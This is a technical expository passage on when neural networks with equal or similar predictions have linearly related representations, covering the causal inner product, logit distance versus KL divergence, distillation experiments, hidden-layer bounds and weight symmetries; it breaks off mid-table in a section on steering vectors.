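
Training a new probe in the other model won't necessarily recover A⁻ᵀw′ either, because training usually penalizes the squared length of the weights, and a general A changes which probes are short. A related problem affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose encoder weights transform like probes and whose decoder directions transform like steering vectors. Applying the right rule to each leaves the feature activations unchanged, but A also transforms the reconstruction error. The transferred SAE therefore has the same squared error as the original on every possible input only if A is a rotation or reflection.

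### What each class of maps preserves

Some common measurements are meaningful under any invertible linear map, while others need a stricter match between the models. In this table, "difference" means a difference between two representations in the same model.

| Property | Invertible linear map | Rigid map | Signed permutation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A linear probe separates two classes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
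| Two differences are parallel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of dimensions a concept occupies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Angle or cosine similarity between two differences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Length (norm) of a difference | No | Yes | Yes |
| Norm of one representation, or cosine between two | No | Only without a translation | Yes |
| A single coordinate carries a concept | No | No | Yes, up to order and sign |

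Uniform rescaling falls between the first two columns because it preserves angles but not lengths. The third row also covers concepts that need more than one direction. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. A linear map can squash the circle into an ellipse, but the ellipse still lies in a plane and the days keep their order around it.

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about representations is only as general as the largest class of maps under which it holds. The claim that a probe separates two classes in both models implies very little about the models' geometry, but the claim that two concepts are at right angles in both models assumes that right angles are meaningful, which equal predictions do not guarantee.

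### Cosines between concept directions

The cosine between two vectors depends on the choice of inner product, and training does not single out the dot product.

The attention layers of a transformer compare "query" vectors with "key" vectors through dot products, so one can multiply the queries by an invertible matrix and change the keys to compensate, leaving the dot products the same. This can change the cosines between keys, which KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses to decide which stored entries to discard. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff could therefore discard different tokens in two parameter settings that compute the same function. They dispute that these cosines explain what the model computes, but not that the method performs well.

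Park and colleagues propose an inner product based on the meaning of concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. The choice between English and French is separable from the choice between male and female, since the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but it is not separable from the choice between English and Russian. A causal inner product makes the unembedding directions of every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

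Finding the inner product by measuring thousands of concepts would be impractical, so Park and colleagues add an assumption about the vocabulary. If we pick a word at random, learning that it is French should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leads to a formula that uses only the unembeddings. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the inner product of two directions u and t as uᵀΣ⁻¹t, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings across the vocabulary. Equivalently, we can "whiten" the unembeddings, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction, and then take dot products.

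A vocabulary of only those four words shows how this works.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "king" and "queen" | (0, 0) and (2, 0) | (0, 0) and (2, 0) |
| "roi" and "reine" | (1, 1) and (3, 1) | (−1, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Male to female, u | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| English to French, t | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Ordinary cosine between u and t | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Σ⁻¹ | rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5) | rows (1, 1) and (1, 5) |
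| uᵀΣ⁻¹t | 0 | 0 |

An invertible matrix relates the two sets of unembeddings, so the models make the same predictions if the embeddings are transformed to compensate. The ordinary cosines have opposite signs in the two models, but the covariance-based inner product is 0 in both. This inner product agrees for any pair of equivalent models that satisfy the diversity condition, because when A⁻ᵀ multiplies the unembeddings, Σ⁻¹ becomes AΣ⁻¹Aᵀ and the factors of A cancel.

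The causal inner product also turns a probe into a steering vector. The unembedding difference u between "queen" and "king" is a probe because its dot product with the embedding is the log ratio of the two words' probabilities. In Model 1, Σ⁻¹u is (2, −2). Adding this to an embedding raises the logit of "queen" relative to "king" by 4 and doesn't change the logit of "roi" relative to "king". Adding u also raises "queen" by 4, but it raises "roi" by 2, which multiplies the odds of "roi" over "king" by more than seven. Park and colleagues prove that the conversion works in general if each concept has enough separable partners. In a model with 1,600 coordinates, every concept would need 1,599 partners whose directions, together with its own, span the space.

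Later work has adopted the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to place texts and tokens in one shared space, and *When Language Representations Interact* treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicular directions Park and colleagues found "occur practically everywhere", including where they should not. Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.025 in size, so near-perpendicularity is weak evidence that two concepts are separable. Whitening can also impose a pattern. With only "cat", "dog" and "fish" in two dimensions, it always turns the three unembeddings into an equilateral triangle, whatever the words mean. A real vocabulary has many more tokens than dimensions,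 so whitening does not fix its geometry so completely. The covariance formula still has the advantage of giving the same cosines in all diverse models of equal width with the same predictions, so the cosines can be compared across those models. But a reader can't infer anything about meaning from a value near zero without comparing it with the values for unrelated concepts.

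## When predictions are close but not equal

Ordinary pairs of models almost never make exactly the same predictions. The theorem about equal predictions would still be useful for them if nearly equal predictions forced a nearly linear relation between the embeddings. Whether they do depends on the measure of closeness. A small logit distance guarantees similar embeddings as long as the logits vary enough, but a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity that training reduces, guarantees almost nothing about the embeddings in practice.

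### Two measures of the difference

For a text x, the KL divergence of a second model p′ from a first model p is

KL = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)], where the sum runs over all outputs y,

and we average it over texts. Each log ratio counts in proportion to the output's probability, so very unlikely outputs hardly matter. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has the same property. If the model p generated the data, the expected loss of any other model exceeds that of p by exactly the KL divergence.

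The logit distance gives every output the same weight. We first centre the logits by subtracting, for each text, their average over all outputs. A centred logit u_y(x) depends only on the predictions, because it equals log p(y | x) minus the average log probability for that text. The squared logit distance is the average over texts of

Σ (u_y(x) − u′_y(x))², where the sum again runs over all outputs.

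*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proves that this is a proper metric, so it is zero only when the predictions are equal.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two models assign almost all the probability to "cat" as the next token, but the tiny probabilities of "dog" and "fish" are swapped in the second model.

| | First model | Second model | Log of the ratio |
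| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "cat" | 0.999899 | 0.999899 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 4.61 |
| "fish" | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

The KL divergence is 0.0001 × 4.61 − 0.000001 × 4.61, or about 0.00046 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The log ratios add up to zero, so they equal the differences between the centred logits. The logit distance is therefore √(4.61² + 4.61²), or about 6.5.

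Suppose both models have the unembeddings (0, 0) for "cat", (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "fish". The embedding then consists of the log ratios of the probabilities of "dog" and "fish" to that of "cat", which gives (−9.2, −13.8) in the first model and (−13.8, −9.2) in the second. If the second model swapped the probabilities of "dog" and "fish" after every text, a matrix that exchanges the coordinates would relate the embeddings. If it swapped them after only some texts, the average KL divergence would be even smaller than 0.00046, but two texts with the same embedding in the first model could have different embeddings in the second. In that case, no function, linear or not, could map the first model's embeddings to the second's.

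### Tiny divergence with unrelated embeddings

In this example only the first model's map fails, on texts where "cat" is nearly certain. Nielsen and colleagues proved more generally that the KL divergence can go to zero while the embeddings of all texts stay fixed and far from linearly related. Their construction permutes the unembeddings and then makes them longer.

We can build a small version with four tokens. In the first model, the unembeddings of "cat", "dog", "fish" and "bird" have length ρ and point east, north, west and south. Each text's embedding has length 1 and points in the direction of its most likely next token. In the second model, "dog" and "fish" swap directions, and the embeddings of the texts that predict them turn to match. Each text keeps the same most likely token, with the same probability. The models' predictions differ only in how they rank the other three tokens.

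No matrix maps the first model's embeddings to the second's. A matrix maps opposite vectors to opposite vectors, but texts that predict "cat" and texts that predict "fish" have opposite embeddings in the first model and perpendicular ones in the second. Adding a constant vector to the matrix's output does not fix this.

If the four kinds of text are equally common, the measures are as follows.

| Length ρ of the unembeddings | Probability of the top token | KL divergence | Logit distance | Mean CCA of the embeddings |
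| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.13 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 | 17.0 | 0.5 |

As the unembeddings grow, both models put nearly all their probability on the same token, and the KL divergence approaches zero. Their logits for the other tokens differ more, but the probabilities of those tokens shrink faster than the differences grow. Mean CCA stays at 0.5 because one combination of coordinates, which separates "cat" and "bird" from "dog" and "fish", matches perfectly, while the other does not match at all.

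The general theorem holds for representations with at least two dimensions and more outputs than dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues also simulated a pair of models with much less similar embeddings. When they raised the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA stayed around 0.001.

A corollary shows that if every input in a dataset has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero training loss while their embeddings remain far from linearly related. Longer unembeddings lower the loss in this construction, so training would not push models away from such solutions. The theorem shows only that these pairs exist, not how often training produces them.

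### What ordinary training produces

The two CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, whose clusters of images were in a different order despite nearly equal losses, show a similar pattern. Nielsen and colleagues attribute this to the mechanism in their proof. But the KL divergence between the two networks was large, so they are not a natural example of dissimilar embeddings with a small KL divergence.

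In a separate experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of different widths to classify random points in a plane. Each class consisted of a slice of the plane and the slice opposite it. The networks had two-dimensional embeddings and three layers of 16 to 256 units. Each width was trained from 20 random initializations, and only networks with an accuracy above 90% were kept. As the networks became wider, their predictions became closer, their representations became more similar, and the variation between pairs shrank.

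They measured closeness with the log-likelihood variance distance, an earlier alternative to the logit distance. It rescales each output's log probabilities by how much they vary and takes the largest disagreement. They proved that if this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity that normally runs from 0 to 1 is at most 2mε, where m is the number of dimensions. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 1/(2m), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55. In the experiment on width, the two measures still tended to fall together where the bound was uninformative, so they are probably more closely connected than the theorem guarantees.

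This fits the finding by Roeder and colleagues that larger contrastive models had more similar representations. It suggests that increasing width makes the learned predictions more consistent, including for unlikely outputs. But these were small networks on an artificial task, and results from 256 units can't be assumed to hold for a language model without measuring it.

### What a small logit distance guarantees

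*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* replaces the exact theorem with three inequalities. Here d is the logit distance and m is the width of both models.

The first concerns mean CCA:

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ).

Across texts, the first model's logits can vary in at most m independent directions, and μ is their variance in the direction where they vary least. The inequality requires μ to be above zero, which makes it a graded version of the diversity condition. The inequality holds for both the embeddings and the unembeddings.

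For the embeddings, the proof works as follows, once we have subtracted each model's average embedding.

1. *Fit a map.* Find the matrix B that predicts f(x) from f′(x) with the smallest average squared error, and let r(x) = f(x) − B f′(x) be the remaining error.
2. *Split the difference in logits.* One part is the effect of r(x) on the first model's logits. The other part is a linear function of f′(x). Least squares leaves r uncorrelated with f′, so the average squares of the two parts add up to at most d². The effect of r alone therefore cannot exceed d².
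3. *Relate the error to CCA.* If a canonical correlation is c, the second model fails to explain a share 1 − c² of the variance in that direction. This error contributes at least μ(1 − c²) to the squared difference in logits. Adding up all m directions gives μ Σ (1 − c²) ≤ d².
4. *Rearrange.* Each c lies between 0 and 1, so c is at least c². Dividing by mμ gives the inequality.

The bound depends on the logit distance relative to the spread of the logits. In the four-token example, d² is 2ρ² and μ is ρ², so the bound is 0 for every ρ, while the true mean CCA is 0.5. In two dimensions, the bound guarantees a mean CCA of at least 0.9 only if d² is at most a fifth of μ.

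The bound becomes uninformative if the logits barely vary in even one direction. A finer version uses the variances in all m directions and also allows models of different widths. It implies a limit on how closely a narrow model can match a wider one's logits. For example, if a teacher has ten dimensions and its student has six, the squared logit distance is at least the sum of the teacher's four smallest logit variances, however long the student trains.

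The second inequality concerns the representation distance introduced earlier, which compares f(x) with A f′(x) for every matrix A computable from a pivot and m other outputs. This distance detects mismatched unembeddings, which the mean CCA of the embeddings can miss even when the predictions are close. The paper constructs two models with eight outputs, identical embeddings and a KL divergence of about 0.002, but with the unembeddings of two pairs of outputs swapped. Mean CCA is 1 for the embeddings and 0.67 for the unembeddings.

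For k outputs, the square root of the average squared distance satisfies

representation distance ≤ √(2m / (k − 1)) × d / σ.

Here σ is the smallest singular value of any matrix L of unembedding differences in the first model, which is the shortest length to which any of these matrices can shrink a vector of length 1. This makes precise the earlier concern about nearly dependent unembeddings. If two tokens have almost the same unembedding, we can choose one as the pivot and use the other for a column of L, so σ is at most the distance between them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens may well contain such a pair, which would make the bound very loose even if most choices of tokens gave consistent matrices.

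The third inequality is the most relevant to interpretability. Suppose a concept has several possible values, such as languages, and a linear probe followed by a softmax gives their exact probabilities in the first model. Let U be the matrix with all the unembeddings as its columns. Under the diversity condition, we can write the probe's weights as W = UK, a combination of unembeddings. Then some linear probe on the second model recovers the concept with

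KL divergence from the concept's probabilities ≤ ½ ‖K‖² d²,

where ‖K‖ is the most that K can stretch a vector of length 1.

The proof also gives a way to build the probe: combine the second model's unembeddings with the same coefficients, W′ = U′K, and keep the constants. The first probe's scores are Kᵀu(x) and the second probe's are Kᵀu′(x), so they differ by at most ‖K‖ times the difference in logits. If the original probe compares the logits of "yes" and "no", ‖K‖ is 1 and the bound is half the squared logit distance. A probe along a direction in which the unembeddings barely vary needs large coefficients, so its guarantee is much weaker. This construction doesn't require fitting a map between the embeddings, but both models must have the same outputs.

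All these results concern final-layer representations, and most assume equal widths. Nelson and colleagues prove a form of near-identifiability for hidden layers under different assumptions.

### Why the bound from KL divergence is too loose

A small KL divergence would be enough if it forced the logit distance to be small. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* shows that it does so only when no probability is too close to zero. If both models give every output a probability of at least τ after every text, and τ is below 1/3, then

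2 KL ≤ d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) KL.

The factor 1/τ makes the upper bound almost useless. In the "cat", "dog" and "fish" example, τ is one in a million and the KL divergence is 0.00046. The logit distance is 6.5, but from the inequalities we can conclude only that it lies between 0.03 and about 590. To guarantee a logit distance below 1, we would need a KL divergence of about one billionth of a nat.

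The situation is worse for language models because τ cannot exceed one divided by the number of tokens. Even in the impossible best case, where a model gives all 50,000 tokens equal probability after every text, guaranteeing a logit distance of at most 1 would require a KL divergence below about 0.00000004. Real models give most tokens probabilities far below 1/50,000, so they would require an even smaller divergence.

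A better proof might improve the logarithmic factor in the bound, but it could not remove the factor 1/τ. Suppose one model gives an outcome the probability 2τ and another gives it τ, with the remaining probability on a single alternative. The log probabilities of the rare outcome differ by log 2, or 0.69, however small τ is, but the KL divergence is at most 1.4τ. Averaging the divergence over both directions, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence in effect does, would not remove the factor either. If the probabilities have no lower limit, the logit distance can become arbitrarily large while the KL divergence goes to zero.

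### Students trained on probabilities and on logits

One way to test these predictions is knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* compares the usual loss, the KL divergence, with two others, the squared logit distance and the sum of absolute differences between logits. The experiments used five teachers per dataset and, for each teacher, five students per loss.

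- Synth is an artificial dataset of points on four spiral arms, divided into seven classes. The embeddings have two dimensions.
- CIFAR-100 is the collection of photographs mentioned earlier. The teachers and students were image networks of different depths, both with 50-dimensional embeddings.
- SUB contains generated pictures of birds from 33 classes. Each picture also has one of 33 altered attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The teachers learned both the class and the attribute, so that their ten-dimensional embeddings would encode both linearly.

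The table compares students trained on KL divergence with those trained on the squared logit distance. All distances are between student and teacher on test data.

| Dataset and loss | Class accuracy | KL divergence | Logit distance | Mean CCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synth, KL | 99.9% | 0.046 | 77 | 0.58 |
| Synth, logits | 99.9% | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, KL | 48.0% | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.52 |
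| CIFAR-100, logits | 49.3% | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.76 |
| SUB, KL | 93% | 0.65 | 373 | 0.42 |
| SUB, logits | 92% | 0.17 | 32 | 0.99 |

On Synth, every student classified almost perfectly, but those trained on KL divergence arranged the classes differently from their teacher. In one example, the teacher placed class 1 between classes 2 and 6. A student trained on absolute logit differences kept this arrangement, but one trained on KL divergence did not.

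On SUB, new linear probes recovered the attribute from the teachers' embeddings with 92% accuracy. Accuracy was 72% for students trained on the squared logit distance, 75% for those trained on absolute differences, and under 6% for those trained on KL divergence, where guessing would give 3%. Yet the students trained on KL divergence were slightly better than their teachers at naming the class.

A likely explanation is that the students received only the teacher's outputs for the 33 classes. When the teacher is confident about the class, any information about the crest's colour must be mostly in the relative scores of the other 32. Training on logits teaches the student these scores, but training on KL divergence gives them very little weight.

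In a further test with one SUB teacher, widening students trained on KL divergence from two to ten dimensions barely improved their attribute accuracy, although they matched the teacher's class accuracy with only three. Students trained on logits needed six dimensions to match the class accuracy, but they recovered the attribute better as their width grew.

CIFAR-100 gives the cleanest comparison of the two measures. Students trained on KL divergence ended up with only a slightly lower KL divergence from the teacher than students trained on logits, but mean CCA still differed by about 0.25. On Synth and SUB, the students trained on logits also had a lower KL divergence, so part of their advantage may come from easier optimisation.

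Similar logit distances don't guarantee similar representation distances either. On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of logit training led to almost the same logit distance, 17.0 and 17.1, but the representation distance was about seven times larger for students trained on absolute differences. The paper suggests that these students' unembeddings may have come closer to being dependent. It leaves distilling large language models to future work.

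### What similar losses and benchmark scores imply

A benchmark score usually depends on which output a model ranks first, and the loss on a text depends on the probability of the token that came next. Neither gives much information about the relative probabilities of the thousands of other tokens, which help to determine the embedding. Equal scores are therefore no reason to assume that two models have linearly related embeddings, or that a probe that works on one has a counterpart on the other. On SUB, the students trained on KL divergence had excellent class accuracy, but a linear probe could find almost no trace of the attribute.

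A small KL divergence can leave embeddings loosely constrained in language models as well as image classifiers, even though many tokens can plausibly follow a text. Fixing an embedding with 768 coordinates requires accurate log ratios for 769 suitable tokens after the same text. If only 20 tokens are plausible, a small KL divergence constrains about 19 directions well and leaves the others much freer, even when the unembeddings are known.

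Similar scores do not show that the representations differ, either, since trained networks are often more alike than these theorems require. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that identifiability results for cross-entropy training may need additional assumptions to guarantee similar representations in practice. Models that are close in KL divergence might also have representations that are similar in a weaker, nonlinear sense. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* cites work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that found more similarity when comparing which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours than when using standard linear measures.

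Anyone who wants to infer similar embeddings from similar predictions should measure the logit distance on the texts of interest and compare it with the spread of the logits. This requires the logits of all tokens, so a service that reveals logits for only the few most likely tokens is not enough. A large distance is harder to interpret because the logits of very unlikely tokens may be partly noise. Two models could then disagree about them without differing in anything a researcher cares about, and a student model trained to match every logit would also copy the noise.

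## Linear relations between intermediate layers

Most interpretability work is on the middle layers of a model. The final-layer theorem does not cover these layers because they affect the logits only through further nonlinear computation. A linear relation between two models' middle layers therefore needs another explanation. Assumptions about the later layers can provide one, but the known assumptions are strong and hard to check in a language model.

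### Different hidden layers with the same outputs

*Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) gives the basic argument. Suppose the next layer multiplies a hidden vector z by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing z with Qz and W with WQ⁻¹ leaves the product Wz and everything computed from it unchanged.

Hidden layers can also differ by a nonlinear recoding. Suppose one network stores a number h at some layer, and another stores h³ and takes the cube root later. When the first stores 1, 2 and 3, the second stores 1, 8 and 27, and no linear map turns one list into the other. Networks with wide enough layers can approximate both the cube and the cube root over a limited range. Two networks can therefore have equal outputs without being linearly related at a hidden layer, if the layers before and after it are flexible enough.

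Even linear networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found all the weights that minimize a two-layer linear network's training error. A hidden layer can carry information that the output does not depend on. If the output is the first of two inputs, one network can store (x₁, 0) in its hidden layer and another can store (x₁, x₂), with output weights (1, 0) in both. A linear map takes the second representation to the first, but no linear map takes the first to the second.

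Braun and colleagues then moved networks at random among these solutions and used linear regression to predict one hidden layer from another. The fit was only slightly better on average when both networks computed the same function. It depended more on whether the hidden layers carried irrelevant information.

Requiring the weights to be as small as possible removes most of this freedom. For example, a network with one hidden unit that must multiply its input x by 4 could use weights of 1 and 4, or 8 and ½. The sum of their squares is smallest when both are 2 or both are −2, so the hidden value must be 2x or −2x. In general, the solutions with the smallest weights agree up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. The solutions most robust to random noise in the weights, which minimise a slightly different sum, also agree up to a rotation or reflection. Robustness to noise in the inputs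 does not have this effect. Braun and colleagues suggest that a preference for small weights or for robustness to weight noise may explain why separately trained systems have similar representations.

They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. Keeping the predicted digits the same is a weaker condition than keeping the outputs equal, since the probabilities could change.

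### Later layers that nearly preserve distances

Nelson and colleagues limit how much the later layers can distort the representation. They require g, the part of the network that maps a hidden representation to the output, to be locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L. For any two nearby representations, g multiplies the distance between them by at least 1/(1 + L) and at most 1 + L. With L = 0.1, two nearby representations at a distance of 1 would have outputs between about 0.91 and 1.1 apart.

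Their Theorem 1 concerns two trained models with the same outputs, g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). If both g and g′ satisfy the bound, there is a rigid map U such that, for essentially every input,

‖f′(x) − U(f(x))‖ ≤ c_D √(2L + L²) Δ.

Here Δ is the diameter of the representation, the largest distance between any two of its points, and c_D is a constant that depends only on the number of dimensions D. The theorem also requires g to be smooth and to map different representations to different outputs. The representations must fill a bounded region that is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

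The proof has four steps.

1. *Join the models.* Go forwards through the later layers of the first model and backwards through those of the second. Because the outputs are equal, this combined map T carries f(x) to f′(x).
2. *Bound the distortion.* Each half changes nearby distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by at most (1 + L)². Convexity extends the bound to points that are far apart.
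3. *Convert to an absolute error.* No distance is larger than Δ, so none changes by more than ((1 + L)² − 1)Δ, which is (2L + L²)Δ.
4. *Find a rigid map.* A theorem from geometry states that a map which nearly preserves all distances lies close to one that preserves them exactly. Such a map is rigid. The square root and c_D come from this theorem.

The conclusion is stronger than the linear relation at the final layer because the assumption excludes stretching. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), used in the first example of equivalent models, stretches some directions by a factor of 1.62. If the first model's later layers preserved distances exactly, the second model's later layers would have to undo this stretch, and L would be 0.62.

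The guarantee is very loose. Nelson and colleagues give c₃ as about 18.8, and under their formula the constant never decreases as D grows. Even in three dimensions, the error bound is smaller than the diameter only if L is below about 0.0014. For the bound to be a tenth of the diameter, L must be about 0.000014.

L is also hard to determine in a large transformer. It is a worst case over all representations and all directions, so computing it requires finding the strongest stretching and shrinking at every point. Trying random directions works in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions a random direction is almost never close to the most distorted one. Nelson and colleagues call this difficulty the main limitation of their work. They point to evidence that common training techniques, such as weight decay and residual connections, keep a network's local stretching factors near 1. But even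 if all these factors lay between 0.9 and 1.1, L could still be 0.11, almost 80 times too large for the bound to be useful in three dimensions.

Applying the theorem to language models raises more basic problems. Two texts with the same likely next word may have different middle-layer vectors but nearly identical final-layer vectors. If the later layers merge such vectors, L is very large or does not exist. Attention also lets the later layers use the vectors of earlier tokens, so the output depends on more than one token's vector. The representation in the theorem would have to include the vectors of all the tokens.

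The proof for GPT-style models also has a gap. It treats the final embeddings as the identified outputs, but equal predictions fix these only up to a linear map, and step 1 requires them to be equal. If the later layers of both models were nearly rigid, the hidden layers would be approximately linearly related instead of rigidly related. We could use the centred logits as the outputs, since equal predictions fix those, but the unembedding matrix would then also have to preserve distances.

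### How closely trained hidden layers agree

Nelson and colleagues tested the predicted trend on small autoencoders, which compressed images of handwritten digits to two numbers and then reconstructed the images from them. The activation function multiplied negative values by a "leak" α, and the linear layers were orthogonal, so the decoder could change distances by a factor of at most 1/α³. This bound is 1 at α = 1, where the network is linear, and 8 at α = 0.5.

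They trained pairs of autoencoders from different starting points, using six values of α with ten seeds each, and discarded the 11 of 60 runs that reconstructed the images poorly. As α approached 1, the measured distortion fell and the error of the best rigid map between the two compressed representations approached zero. Autoencoders trained separately on each digit showed the same pattern, so differences in how the networks arranged the digits cannot explain this pattern.

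This supports the predicted direction, but not the size of the bound. At α = 0.9 the guaranteed factor is 1.37, which would allow an error of more than twice the diameter. The pairs that agreed best were also nearly linear networks, which should agree up to a rotation anyway.

They also compared pretrained models, including the two copies of Pythia-160M mentioned earlier, ResNet-18 image classifiers, and two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of a picture. The models in one of the autoencoder pairs differed in size. The errors below are averages, given as a share of the diameter.

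| Pair | Representation compared | Permutation | Rigid | Linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | Penultimate layer | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | Average of the patch vectors | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | Average of the patch vectors | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | Penultimate layer | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Only the masked autoencoder measurements use a representation that nonlinear layers then process. The penultimate layer of Pythia or ResNet-18 feeds the last matrix multiplication, so those pairs are relevant to the final-layer theorem. No measurement covers a middle layer of a language model. Even the masked autoencoders match the intermediate-layer theorem only loosely, because the decoder takes the individual patch vectors as input, not their average.

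The results do not follow the theory closely. Theorem 1 predicts a nearly rigid relation for the autoencoders, yet allowing any linear map instead of a rigid one cut their error by a further 54 to 67%. For Pythia and ResNet-18, where the final-layer theorem predicts only a linear relation, the reduction was about 13 to 15%. Some of the gain may be overfitting, because a linear map has about twice as many free parameters as a rigid one and Nelson and colleagues fitted and scored each map on the same data. The scale is also hard to interpret, because a single outlying representation can enlarge the diameter and make every error look small, and there is no baseline such as always predicting the average.

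### Symmetries that the architecture allows

A real network can't undo every recoding, because its later layers have a fixed form. A symmetry of the weights is a change to them that leaves the network's function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these symmetries for common components. In a ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, we can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the function, but we can't rotate the neurons into each other, because applying ReLU before a rotation gives a different result from applying it after.

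The symmetry of the residual stream depends on the normalisation step before each block. Many current language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotating a vector does not change its root mean square. *ARO* (2026) uses this to show that, without gains, one can rotate the whole residual stream by any amount if one also rotates every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

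Gains rule out most of these rotations. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that if the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, the only rotations and reflections left are signed permutations. For example, with gains of 2 and 1, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into about (1.70, 1.13). If we swap the coordinates and flip one sign, the input becomes (−4, 3). If we also swap the gains, the output is about (−1.13, 1.70), which is the original output with the same swap and sign flip. No choice of gains would work after a 45-degree rotation, because the rotated operation mixes the coordinates.

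LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so flipping a single sign changes the result.

| Where the change is made | Changes that other weights can undo exactly |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden layer without an activation function | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU layer | Reordering neurons and rescaling each by a positive number |
| Queries and keys of an attention head | Any invertible matrix on the queries, with a matching change to the keys |
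| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Reordering coordinates and flipping all signs together |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm and distinct gains | Reordering coordinates and flipping any of the signs |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains merged into nearby matrices | Any rotation or reflection |

Sweeney checked the rules on seven models. Permitted changes altered the logits by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error, while flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, altered them by up to 106. Sweeney also trained a small weight update that made Qwen2.5-1.5B classify film reviews with 94.5% accuracy, then moved it to a relabelled copy of the model. Accuracy was 94.4% with the correct signed permutation, but fell to 52.3%, about the same as without the update, when the order was correct and the sign flips were left out.

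A claim such as "coordinate 17 of the residual stream encodes refusal" therefore depends on an arbitrary labelling. Distances are less arbitrary at intermediate layers than at the final layer, because RMSNorm uses the vector's length, and a general stretch of the residual stream would change that length in a way the weights could not exactly undo.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) suggest in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that neurons inside a layer of a ReLU network may be worth studying individually, because the network's symmetries never mix them.

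Two networks can compute the same function without being related by a symmetry of the weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that nearly every ReLU architecture has a region of weight settings where the function determines the weights, apart from reordering and positive rescaling. In other regions, the weights can vary in further ways without changing the function, even though no neuron is redundant. The identifiability result applies to networks that have the same architecture and agree on every input, so it does not contradict the elephants of Braun and colleagues, which required only the same predicted digit on a finite set of images.

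Separately trained models do not compute the same function, so they differ by much more than a symmetry. Sweeney used about 70,000 activations to fit maps between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs. He scored the maps on new data by R², the share of the variance that a map explains. The best signed permutation scored −0.72, worse than always predicting the average. The best rotation or reflection scored 0.15, and a general linear map, fitted with a penalty on large weights, scored 0.47. Only 15 of the 1,536 coordinates matched the same partner with the same sign in all four text samples he compared.

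The general linear map is not a symmetry of the architecture, so relabelling the weights cannot explain its partial success. The theorems above don't predict that success either. In other cases, a common origin is a simpler explanation. When models were fine-tuned from the same base, 96 to 100% of their coordinates stayed in place.

### Many steering vectors for one trait

A steering vector can be ambiguous even when the model and its coordinates are fixed. If a direction has no effect on the later layers' output, adding it to a steering vector changes nothing observable. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors therefore steer a model equally well, and that a vector's success does not show that it is the model's representation of a trait.

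Let F be the computation from a middle layer to the logits. Two steering vectors v and v′ are exactly equivalent if F(h + αv) = F(h + αv′) for every text's representation h and every steering strength α. Venkatesh and Kurapath's proposition replaces F with its linear approximation, F(h) + αJv, where the Jacobian J contains the slopes of F at h. Adding any v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to v leaves this approximation unchanged. They do not prove that language models have exactly equivalent pairs of steering vectors.

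A small example shows the difference. Let F(h) = h₁ + h₂², and compare the steering vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| Representation h | Strength α | Output with (1, 0) | Output with (1, 1) |
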